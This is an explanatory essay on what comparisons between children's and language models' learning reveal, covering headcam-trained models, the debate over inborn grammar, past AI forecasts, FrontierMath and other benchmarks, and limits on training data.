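Other researchers have trained models on what particular children saw and heard. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published the best-known attempt in *Science* in 2024. They used recordings from a head-mounted camera that a boy called Sam wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings total 61 hours, with 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024). They cover about 1% of Sam's waking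 hours and contain some 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*.

The model learned by association. It turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training adjusted the model so that frames and utterances from the same moment got similar lists and those from different moments got dissimilar ones. If Sam's parents often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the lists for the word and for images of balls gradually became more similar. When the researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* also reports the 62% figure.

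Vong's model had none of the inborn assumptions that some theorists think babies need for learning words, such as that a new word names a whole object and not its colour. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who was not involved, calls the result an elegant demonstration that infants may not need many specialised built-in mechanisms, in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* That conclusion is reasonable for words like "ball" and "car". But the model received transcripts in which the words were already separated, while a baby has to find them in a stream of sound. The model's task, matching words with pictures, also involved no grammar.

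### Twenty families

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) also looked at grammar. They used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, had worn head cameras. They trained separate models on each family's talk, and others on all the families' talk combined, which came to 2.8 million tokens. On Frank's estimate of what an average child hears, that is only four or five months of language.

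On a grammar test like BLiMP, limited to words from the transcripts, models trained on one family's talk averaged 55 to 58%, a little above guessing. The best model trained on all 20 families reached 67%. The models were also tested on world knowledge by having them choose the more plausible of two continuations of an everyday scene. They scored 50%, the same as guessing, however much of the families' talk they had been trained on.

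The likely reason is that people at home seldom state what everyone can see. A two-year-old finds out that cups fall by dropping one, so nobody needs to tell her. A model trained only on the transcript gets "Oh dear!" but no description of the cup falling. The models did improve on the same test when Feng and colleagues trained them on up to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between parents and children. GPT-4 wrote these conversations to cover many different situations, so they may have stated more of these everyday facts.

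Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families had scores that differed by several points. The variety and structure of the language seemed to matter as well as the quantity, though with only 20 families and 175 measured features, some of these connections could be accidental. Children tended to learn words earlier when the models could predict those words easily, but a simple count of how often each word occurs predicted the timing at least as well as any model.

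### The first thousand days

In the largest such project, researchers at Princeton University put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes with 17 babies between 2022 and 2025 (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). The devices ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings. Parents could have anything deleted, and asked for this 101 times. The children can have their recordings deleted when they turn 18.

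Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used the data from eight of the children to train one model per child. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* in November that *Science* had published the work. Each child's recordings contained between 6 and 27 million words. The models learned from sound rather than text. To remove background noise, the researchers transcribed the recordings and trained the models on a computer voice reading the transcripts.

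Each model began with random settings and trained on its child's recordings day by day, in order. One part learned to sort the sound, 20 milliseconds at a time, into 512 types. Another learned to predict which type would come next. The researchers give the fullest description for a girl they call Coral. After about 15 months of her recordings, the types had come to match 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English.

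The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sequence of sounds at least 15 times. By this measure, the models learned the words on a standard parents' checklist at nearly the same ages as the children came to understand them, with an average difference of 22 days.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the researchers adjusted three of each model's settings, including its learning speed, to fit the child it was meant to imitate. A model adjusted this way will tend to match the child's timing, and the models only partly reproduced how steeply the children progressed. A stricter test would fix the settings using a child's first year and then predict her second. The parents had also stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months, so the children's later figures are projections. The children and the models were also doing different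 things, since a child understands "milk" when she looks for the milk, while the model only had to anticipate how the word would sound.

The results on quantity do not depend on matching a child's timing. With all of Coral's recordings, her model learned nearly all of the 649 checklist words by 24 months. With 30% of each day's speech it learned 80, and with 10% it learned none. One pass through the speech was not enough. At the end of each day the model had to go over earlier speech, mostly from recent days, until it had processed 25 to 30 times the day's amount. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the brain replaying experiences during sleep. Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, so her model processed at least 250 million. It is unknown whether a sleeping baby replays speech on that scale. If she doesn't, the model needed far more practice than she did.

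### Do children need inborn grammar?

In 1965, Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with part of it. The sentences a child hears fit endlessly many grammars. "Is the dog hungry?", for instance, fits both the correct rule for questions and a wrong one. A child would not be able to identify the right grammar from correct sentences alone, yet children in the same community all arrive at much the same one. Chomsky concluded that something inborn and specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar, rules out most of the alternatives. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

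The psychologist Steven Piantadosi gave the best-known reply in 2023, in a chapter called *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. A language model starts with random numbers and a general procedure for improving its predictions. It has no built-in nouns, clauses or rule for questions, yet it ends up writing grammatical English. So a learner can acquire grammar from examples without Universal Grammar.

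Today's language models refute the claim that examples could never be enough to master a language, since one working case disproves an impossibility. They also shift the burden of proof to defenders of inborn grammar, who could once point out that no general learning procedure had come close to mastering English. Now that several have, these defenders have to explain why a child's general abilities would not be enough.

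But Chomsky's argument was about children, who don't get trillions of words. Bazin and colleagues make this objection to Piantadosi and others who share his view. With a child's amount of text, models fall short on BLiMP and do worst on the rules that linguists have used to argue for inborn grammar. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found the same in 2024 with questions such as "Which article did you file without reading?", where "which article" is the object of both verbs. Yedetore's transformer preferred the correct version of such sentences over a faulty one only 31% of the time.

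Bazin and colleagues add that these failures do not prove that children are born knowing grammar. A small model's failure to form questions shows only that one design, learning from text alone, did not find the rule. A child also hears the sentence's intonation, sees the barking dog and wants an answer. Any of these might help her notice that the words "the dog that is barking" belong together, even if she was born with no knowledge of grammar.

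The studies of real children's recordings address different parts of the dispute. Vong's and Raviv's models are evidence against the need for inborn knowledge of words and speech sounds, but neither study tested whether a model could form a sentence. The results for "a" and "the" pose problems for both sides. Small models learned to combine these words freely with nouns, the more purely grammatical part, from as little as a million words, which is consistent with Piantadosi's view. They mostly failed to learn how to take account of what the other speaker had just said, but Universal Grammar would not explain how children learn this either.

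Researchers could test the argument without perfectly imitating childhood. They could train two models on the same 10 million words, each passage once, and build into one of them a preference for grouping words into phrases within phrases. If only that model learned to form the question about the barking dog, the case for some inborn structure would be much stronger, although the preference might also be useful for music or planning. If the ordinary model learned it too, the standard example of the poverty of the stimulus would no longer hold. On BLiMP, general improvements in design, helped by much repetition of the training text, have already raised the best score after 100 million words from GPT-2's 0.75 to 0.86 without any added rules of grammar. No comparable improvement has yet appeared in forming questions.

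## Have comparisons with children predicted what machines did next?

People who compare a machine with a child often do so to show how far artificial intelligence still has to go. Researchers and journalists made such comparisons well before today's chatbots, and some of their claims can now be checked against what happened.

### Statements from 2013 to 2026

In July 2013, the University of Illinois at Chicago announced the result of the ConceptNet test under the title *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*. Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, said programs were "still very far" from answering comprehension questions as well as an 8-year-old. A journalist at Gizmodo called the title nonsense and predicted that an AI as smart as a child was 25 to 50 years away.

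ConceptNet's score gave no reason to expect that it would soon match a five-year-old. A child who is average at 4 is usually average at 5 because she spends the year learning, but ConceptNet did not learn over time, and adding facts to it did not reliably raise its score. The machines that later became good at comprehension were language models, which share almost nothing with ConceptNet's design. Rakshit and colleagues found that by 2026 GPT-5 was better than adults at short comprehension questions in English. That was 13 years after Sloan's remark, but he gave no date, so nobody can say whether 13 years counts as "very far". The journalist's prediction is still unresolved because its range runs from 2038 to 2063.

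Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, compared programs with children to temper enthusiasm for those that had mastered one thing. In O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism*, he said that "my six-year-old is a lot smarter than AlphaGo", the program that had beaten champions at the board game Go, because the boy could more or less cross the street. He later told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old, and that he would not trust it to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. He was right about both programs, but a few years after GPT-3, a newer model passed the bar exam for American lawyers.

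In January 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the methods behind language models, wrote that current systems could not follow who did what to whom in a story. He thought they had "no real sense of time, or place, or causality". The Next Web (2020) reported this in an article that called AI "still dumber than a baby". Marcus took GPT-2's failures as a sign that researchers should invest in different approaches.

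The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed with Marcus, and also used a child for comparison. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had asked GPT, and the child did "a little better". Alexander argued that people's understanding of the world is also a messy collection of thought patterns, so silly mistakes don't prove that a machine lacks some essential part. In a later post, *My Bet*, he bet that larger models would stop making such mistakes. On questions about who did what to whom, his prediction has held up well, at least in English (several good models were still close to guessing in Japanese). But developers had also trained the newer models to reason step by step, so size was not the only change.

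In the magazine Nautilus in 2024, the writer Erik Larson compared the forthcoming GPT-5 with a five-year-old. Mind Matters' *When an Advanced AI Faces Off Against a Five-Year-Old…* (2024) quotes him as expecting it to solve problems like someone with a PhD but probably not to "know much of anything about how the world works". GPT-5 later beat the average adult at experimenting to find out which objects made a machine run. But that was a small text game, and "how the world works" is too broad for any one test to show whether he was right.

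Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that an AI could pass the bar exam but not load a dishwasher. Citi Newsroom reports his view that a 10-year-old could learn to load one in ten minutes. In February 2024 he asked why models weren't as smart as a cat, in remarks reprinted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*. By April he was calling language models "a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence, according to The Next Web (2024). Language models have since proved theorems, but this doesn't refute LeCun's claim, which was about all of human intelligence, including physical skills that proving theorems doesn't require.

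He also estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the largest models. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, published after he left Meta to start a company, his figures for the two are about equal. Whether the models or his way of counting changed, a ratio that drops from 50 to about 1 in about two years is a poor measure.

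Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, probably made the most optimistic forecast. In 2024 he likened the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. Judging by mathematics, his forecast has held up well. But he based his rate of progress on trends in computing power and algorithms, and used the ages only to illustrate it.

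Other sceptics have made forecasts without comparing AI with children. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said in a Stanford GSB article (2017) that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years. He later said in Time's *Andrew Ng* that general AI "feels quite far", and that larger versions of existing models would not be enough without further breakthroughs. In late 2025 he still thought it a distant possibility, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*. These forecasts are as hard to check as those based on comparisons with children, because Ng did not specify what would count as a breakthrough.

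Most of the sceptics described the systems of their day accurately, but their comparisons with children were much less useful for predicting which weakness would disappear next, or when.

### What a forecast needs

To predict when machines will gain an ability, a forecaster needs a scale that fits both today's machines and later ones, a measured rate of progress along it, and evidence linking a given point on the scale to that ability. Psychologists have all three for children, from norms and records of children who have since grown up. A single comparison between a machine and a child gives only one point, on a scale made for children.

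Kosinski's false-belief test results could be turned into a forecast by calculating a rate of progress, though he did not do this himself. In 2023 he matched a GPT-3 model from 2020 with children of three and a half, and davinci-003, from November 2022, with children of seven. The difference is 3.5 years of age in about 2.5 calendar years, or 1.4 a year. At that rate, models would match 18-year-olds in 2030.

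When he added stories in which the person's belief is true, davinci-003 scored below the average 3-year-old. GPT-4, released four months later, matched 6-year-olds. These results imply a new rate of at least nine years of age per calendar year. At that rate, models would have reached the level of 18-year-olds by the middle of 2024. Davinci-003 was the same program in both calculations, and only the questions and the marking had changed.

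Even a reliable date for when models will pass these tests would not show what else those models can do. An 18-year-old who passes can also keep a secret, comfort a friend and notice that someone is lying. Nobody has shown that a model with the same score can do these things, and Sahin and colleagues' study of attention heads gives a reason to doubt it, because their models seemed to pass by keeping track of outdated information in general.

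### Skills in a different order

A child's body, brain and schooling largely set the order in which she learns things. She grasps before she points, talks before she reads and counts before she does algebra, so anyone who knows what she can do now can guess what she will learn next.

Etzioni told Voices in AI (2017) that he and his university colleagues once spent a summer trying to take a machine up the same "developmental ladder" as a child, starting at six months. He thought they could surely build something that said "dada" or "mama" and work up from there. They found that even a very young child's language is closely tied to her body and her gaze. Later language models skipped those steps, and GPT-3 could write an essay without having been trained on pictures.

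The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the general pattern in the 1980s. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He argued that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

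For today's models, the order also depends on what developers can train. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones, so developers need a way to tell which are right. The method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

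In 2026, AI showed a mix of abilities that would be very strange in a person. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. Adamczewski and Bloom mention both results in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Between those dates, Tan and colleagues reported that none of 22 models did clearly better than guessing at telling a rotated shape from its mirror image, a task taken from tests for schoolchildren.

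These results show that the AI industry built a program that could refute a conjecture in geometry without first building programs that could reliably rotate a shape. A mathematician who settled an open question in geometry, by contrast, would almost certainly pass the children's test. But the studies tested different models, and Tan and colleagues tested none as strong as Fable 5, so the results do not show that a single program can refute such a conjecture and still fail to rotate a shape.

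Human ability is no natural stopping point either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI to a train that may pass through the station for human-level intelligence without slowing down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argued that people exaggerate the gap between a dull person and Einstein because they usually compare people only with one another. On a scale that also includes mice and possible machines, the two are very close together. A machine could therefore spend years below the dull person's level and then pass Einstein's soon after reaching it.

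Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the larger picture behind this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as something like a separate species and compare it with electricity and the internet. Mental rotation also fits poorly with the image of a single train, because machines have passed people on some tasks and made little progress on others. Neither objection undermines the narrower point that there is no reason for a machine's improvement to stop at an average adult's score, or a child's.

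### One test, many models

Scores on a fixed test can provide a common scale and a rate of progress, which a child's age does not. The best recent example is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI with answers that a computer can check. Mathematics professors and postdocs wrote most of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. For each one, they spent several weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a problem.

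When Tier 4 opened on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved. The table shows some of the results in between.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
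|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | about 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | corrected | 97.6% |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the GPT-5 Pro score from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When the researchers ran GPT-5 Pro twice, it solved six problems each time but not the same six, so a difference of one or two problems between models means little.

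The test changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI released a new version to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7 of the original 50. Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score doubled as a result, although the model had not changed.

Removing problems explains little of that jump. GPT-5.5 had solved about 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Even if it had failed all seven removed problems, its score on the remaining 41 would have been only 41%. Most of the increase probably came from problems where the wording or the official answer had been wrong. The start of the series is less affected. o4-mini scored 6.3% by solving three problems. Even if all three were among the 30 or so that needed no correction, it would have scored only about 10% on those. So on sound problems, the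 best score rose from 10% or less to almost 100% in 14 months.

In November 2025, Epoch AI also gave models ten times as many tokens for each problem because the models were increasingly running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Some of the later progress may therefore reflect the larger token allowance.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions. If its models had learned those solutions, they should have done better on those problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the model had learned the solutions.

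People forecast badly even with a series like this. In May 2026, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, gave a 30% chance that the highest score by the end of the year would be between 60 and 70%, and only a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. Astra passed 90% about four months later. Part of the error came from the June corrections, but the traders had also underestimated the models.

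### After the test runs out

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems on Tier 4, or 97.6%, so Tier 4 is almost useless for measuring the next model. Adamczewski and Bloom built a harder test from 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, all from the collection of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each AI works without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem, and has to write a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four AIs solved none. Solving two problems that mathematicians had not solved is hardly a poor result, but nobody could have predicted the 3% from Astra's score on Tier 4.

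Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a fixed list because announcements of solved problems don't include the number of failed attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000, a success rate of 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The problems were different, so the two rates don't show that AI was getting worse at mathematics.

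The First Proof project (2026) gives AI systems ten new research problems in each round, which keeps the answers out of their training data. In October 2026, OpenAI's model solved seven, two more than in the previous round, and the cost fell from $117 to $36. Because the problems change each round, however, one set may be easier than another.

A percentage score cannot rise above 100. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, avoids this limit by measuring how long people need for the tasks that models can complete. On its original chart, this length doubled every four months. At that rate, a model that could manage one-hour tasks would have a successor that managed eight-hour tasks a year later and 64-hour tasks the year after. The measure has an obvious meaning for an employer. But METR needs people to do the longer tasks, or at least estimate how long they would take, and a clean test task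 may be easier than the same work in an office.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such projections with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do at work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the figures come from different kinds of work.

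Indexes combine many benchmarks, so researchers can keep using them after any one benchmark is saturated. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Like a language age, a single index number hides such differences between skills, though researchers can recalculate it for every new model.

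How a tester connects the model to the test can affect the score more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to find out what to do. Buntz (2026) reported in *R&D World* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard arrangement and nearly perfectly with OpenAI's own adapter. A trend line that mixed the two arrangements would show a large improvement that had not occurred.

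### Weaknesses that lasted

Some of the weaknesses sceptics noticed lasted, especially those involving vision and space. In 2026, models still failed at mental rotation, and visual mistakes still caused most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, although the best models made few mistakes on it overall. A prediction in 2024 that spatial problems would outlast most language problems would have been correct.

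Comparisons with children helped researchers find this weakness, but did not predict that it would outlast others. Marcus had listed understanding a story alongside having a sense of place, and models improved much faster at understanding stories. The weakness need not be permanent. Specialised networks already rotate shapes very well, so general models may lag partly because developers have put more effort into other things.

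A more general version of the sceptics' case drops the comparison with children. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced when they attempted open-ended AI research. METR found something similar when it added open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

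Todd (2026) replies in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that this confuses being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In his view, the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and models carry over some of what they learn from mathematics and code. He allows that a few abilities, such as creative writing and judging which research questions are worth pursuing, may be improving more slowly.

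To show that a gap is growing, researchers have to measure both kinds of task at least twice. The rejected papers and the useless evaluations are strong evidence that there is a gap, but each is a single measurement, so Todd is right that they don't establish a rate. His own examples have a different problem, because tracking an open-ended skill requires a fixed way of scoring it, which may make the skill easier to train. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, with experts judging the results.

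## Does children's faster learning show a limit to what AI can reach?

Scores that have risen for years can stop rising if whatever drove them runs out. Much of the progress in language models came from training them on more text, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that text. Some people conclude that today's methods are heading for a ceiling. The strongest version of their argument has four premises:

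1. Models need far more data than children to learn the same thing.
2. Good data are finite, and developers will soon have used them up.
3. Models need so much data because they lack some mechanism of learning that people have.
4. Without that mechanism, a model can improve only by getting more data.

Therefore, progress will stall short of human ability.

Hardly anyone disputes that models need more language than children, and Frank (2023) put the difference at four or five orders of magnitude. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much text exists. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the models are missing something, and says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also expects that another hundredfold increase in scale would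 help but not transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, makes a similar case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

Sutskever, Patel and Yann LeCun do not conclude that AI in general will stall. Sutskever expects a new age of research, and Patel thinks models that learn inefficiently may still do a great deal of office work. LeCun comes closest to predicting a stall, but only for language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

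### What a four-year-old takes in through her eyes

LeCun's best-known calculation seems at first to contradict the idea that children learn from less. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours (about 11 hours a day) and that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. He compares this with a model trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each:

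Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

Model: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

On these figures, the child has taken in 58 times as much data as the model. The multiplication is right, but the result depends almost entirely on how we count what the eye receives. A reader who checked the figures in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* found a source that puts the optic nerve's data rate about ten times lower. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as roughly 30 tokens of text, which gives a very different result.

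| Way of counting | Child's sight by age 4 | Text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun in 2024, 20 million bytes a second | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | child's, 58 times |
| The same with 2 million bytes a second | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | child's, 6 times |
| LeCun's later figures, in The Next Web | about 10¹⁴ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes | about equal |
| 30 tokens a second | 1.7 × 10⁹ tokens | 10¹³ tokens | model's, 5,800 times |

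Counting raw bytes overstates how much there is to learn from sight. At 20 million bytes a second, a baby who looked at a blank ceiling for 278 hours would take in as many bytes as the model's whole training text. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is highly compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more information than a byte of vision. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but thinks it is also full of information about how the world works. Counting 30 tokens a second understates how much there is to learn, because it leaves out most of the detail in a scene.

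The calculation changes what the gap between children and models means. On Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month, an average child has heard about 27 million words by age four, and LeCun's model gets about 370,000 tokens for every word the child has heard. The child has also had four years of sight, touch and movement, which the model lacks. If that experience explains the gap, she may not be an unusually efficient learner, because she would have learned from a different kind of data. The argument would then set a limit on training with text alone. LeCun says roughly the same, and allows that a simulated world might substitute for the physical one.

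Patel replies that people who are blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes, yet they learn to talk and reason as well as anyone. Sight therefore can't explain most of the child's advantage in language. But blind children still handle objects, move around and talk with people who respond to them, so experience of the world in general could explain that advantage.

### A slow learner can still go far

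An inefficient learner can still reach a high level if it gets enough data. Suppose one pupil learns a word after hearing it 10 times and another only after hearing it 10,000 times. The second pupil is a thousand times less efficient, but if she hears 10,000 times as much speech, with enough different words in it, she will end up knowing ten times as many words.

A company can train a model on more text than a person could read in a lifetime and then copy the result. Patel compares the model to someone with a strange learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent programmer. Training such a person would make no sense, but training a model this way can make excellent sense because the company pays for the training once and then uses it in billions of conversations.

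In mathematics, a model that learns inefficiently has already reached a high level. GPT-6 Astra learned from vastly more text than any mathematician, and it solved two of the open Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom collected. So the amount of data a model needs does not predict its final level unless the data run out first.

### How much text is left?

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of human text is about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). This figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the rest more than once. They gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives the same range for the stock and says the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

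DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in 2026 are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Epoch AI finds that training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate a set the size of DeepSeek's would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2028. The date is rough, since DeepSeek's total may include repeated or machine-written text and other companies may already use more.

In 2022 the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, which proved too pessimistic. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than hand-picked books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. Researchers also found that a model could train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another two to five times.

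Still, human text is finite, and what remains will bring only moderate progress by itself. In the scaling law from DeepMind's experiments, nine times more text removes about 47% of the loss that more data can remove. Making models bigger doesn't help much either, as Patel points out. In a well-balanced model, too little data and too few parameters contribute about equally to the removable loss. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the part due to too few parameters, and could then reach the same total loss with about a tenth of the data. Children need thousands of times less data than models do, so their learning can't follow the same curve.

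### What developers have added

Developers are already supplementing human-written text before it runs out, partly with synthetic data, which models write themselves. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. At that rate, they would produce more in a year than DeepSeek used to train V4. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. In a talk, Rogers (2026), who studies language models, explained why it may fail elsewhere. A model can get better at the form of a summary by writing endless examples, but it can't invent the facts that belong in one, so it can do this without learning anything new about the world.

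Reinforcement learning, which has worked well in mathematics and code, removes part of this objection. The program that checks the answers gives the model new information about which attempts were right. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human problems and answers, from which its training generated trillions of tokens of attempts.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, and training can build on that success. If the chance is one in a billion, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, and training has nothing to strengthen. Patel argues that this is why companies first pay experts for so many worked examples. He says that each skill, even polishing Word documents, takes hundreds of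 experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations. For tasks with no automatic check, developers can use another model as a judge, but its mistakes then become part of the training.

Epoch AI estimates that images and video could increase the public stock of data tenfold or more, but they are hard to learn from. A model can give a probability to every possible next token, but not to every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what painting will appear on the wall, so a program trained to predict every pixel produces a blur. LeCun worked on this problem for years and told Manyika that learning from video had proved much harder than learning from text.

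His alternative is to predict an abstract description of the scene, so that a program can predict that a dropped bottle will fall without predicting where each droplet will land. The Next Web reports that he raised about $1 billion for a company to develop this, and that its models can already detect impossible events in videos. That result is promising but still far from a robot that can clear a table. Vision is still a weakness of general models.

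AI developers will soon run out of good human-written text to train on, but probably not good video, and a shortage of data matters little for tasks where a computer can check the answers.

### Is something missing?

Evolution could explain the data gap without any mechanism missing from models. On this view, a baby's ancestors did her pretraining over hundreds of millions of years, so comparing her with a model that starts from random numbers is unfair. Patel objects, as Dupoux does, that genes hold too little information. They hold about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. But evolution could have found a better learning procedure, which is the mechanism Patel thinks models lack.

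If he is right, the procedure takes up less storage than a film on a phone. That makes it more plausible that engineers could eventually write one, though a short program can be very hard to find. A missing mechanism would limit AI only if nobody ever discovered it and nothing else could produce the same abilities. Children's faster learning shows that at least one efficient way of learning exists, but it supports neither condition.

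Patel's second reply to the evolutionary explanation for children's faster learning raises a more serious problem for today's models. Even after pretraining, they seem to need huge numbers of examples for each new skill, whereas an educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A trained model should be compared with an adult learning a new language, who already knows one, rather than with a child learning to talk, who starts with none.

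### A grammar book for Kalamang

Such a comparison was possible with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, because it has almost no presence online. In an experiment published in 2024, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and example sentences, and had them translate from English into Kalamang. A person who didn't speak the language did the same task with the same materials. The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one.

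*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first model result was 45.8, while the person scored 57.0. That model could not take in the whole book at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could, and it scored 59.1 later the same year.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) notes that the comparison used only 50 short, easy test sentences in each direction of translation, and that the person may have learned from some of them while doing the test. A lead of 2.1 points is therefore best read as a tie.

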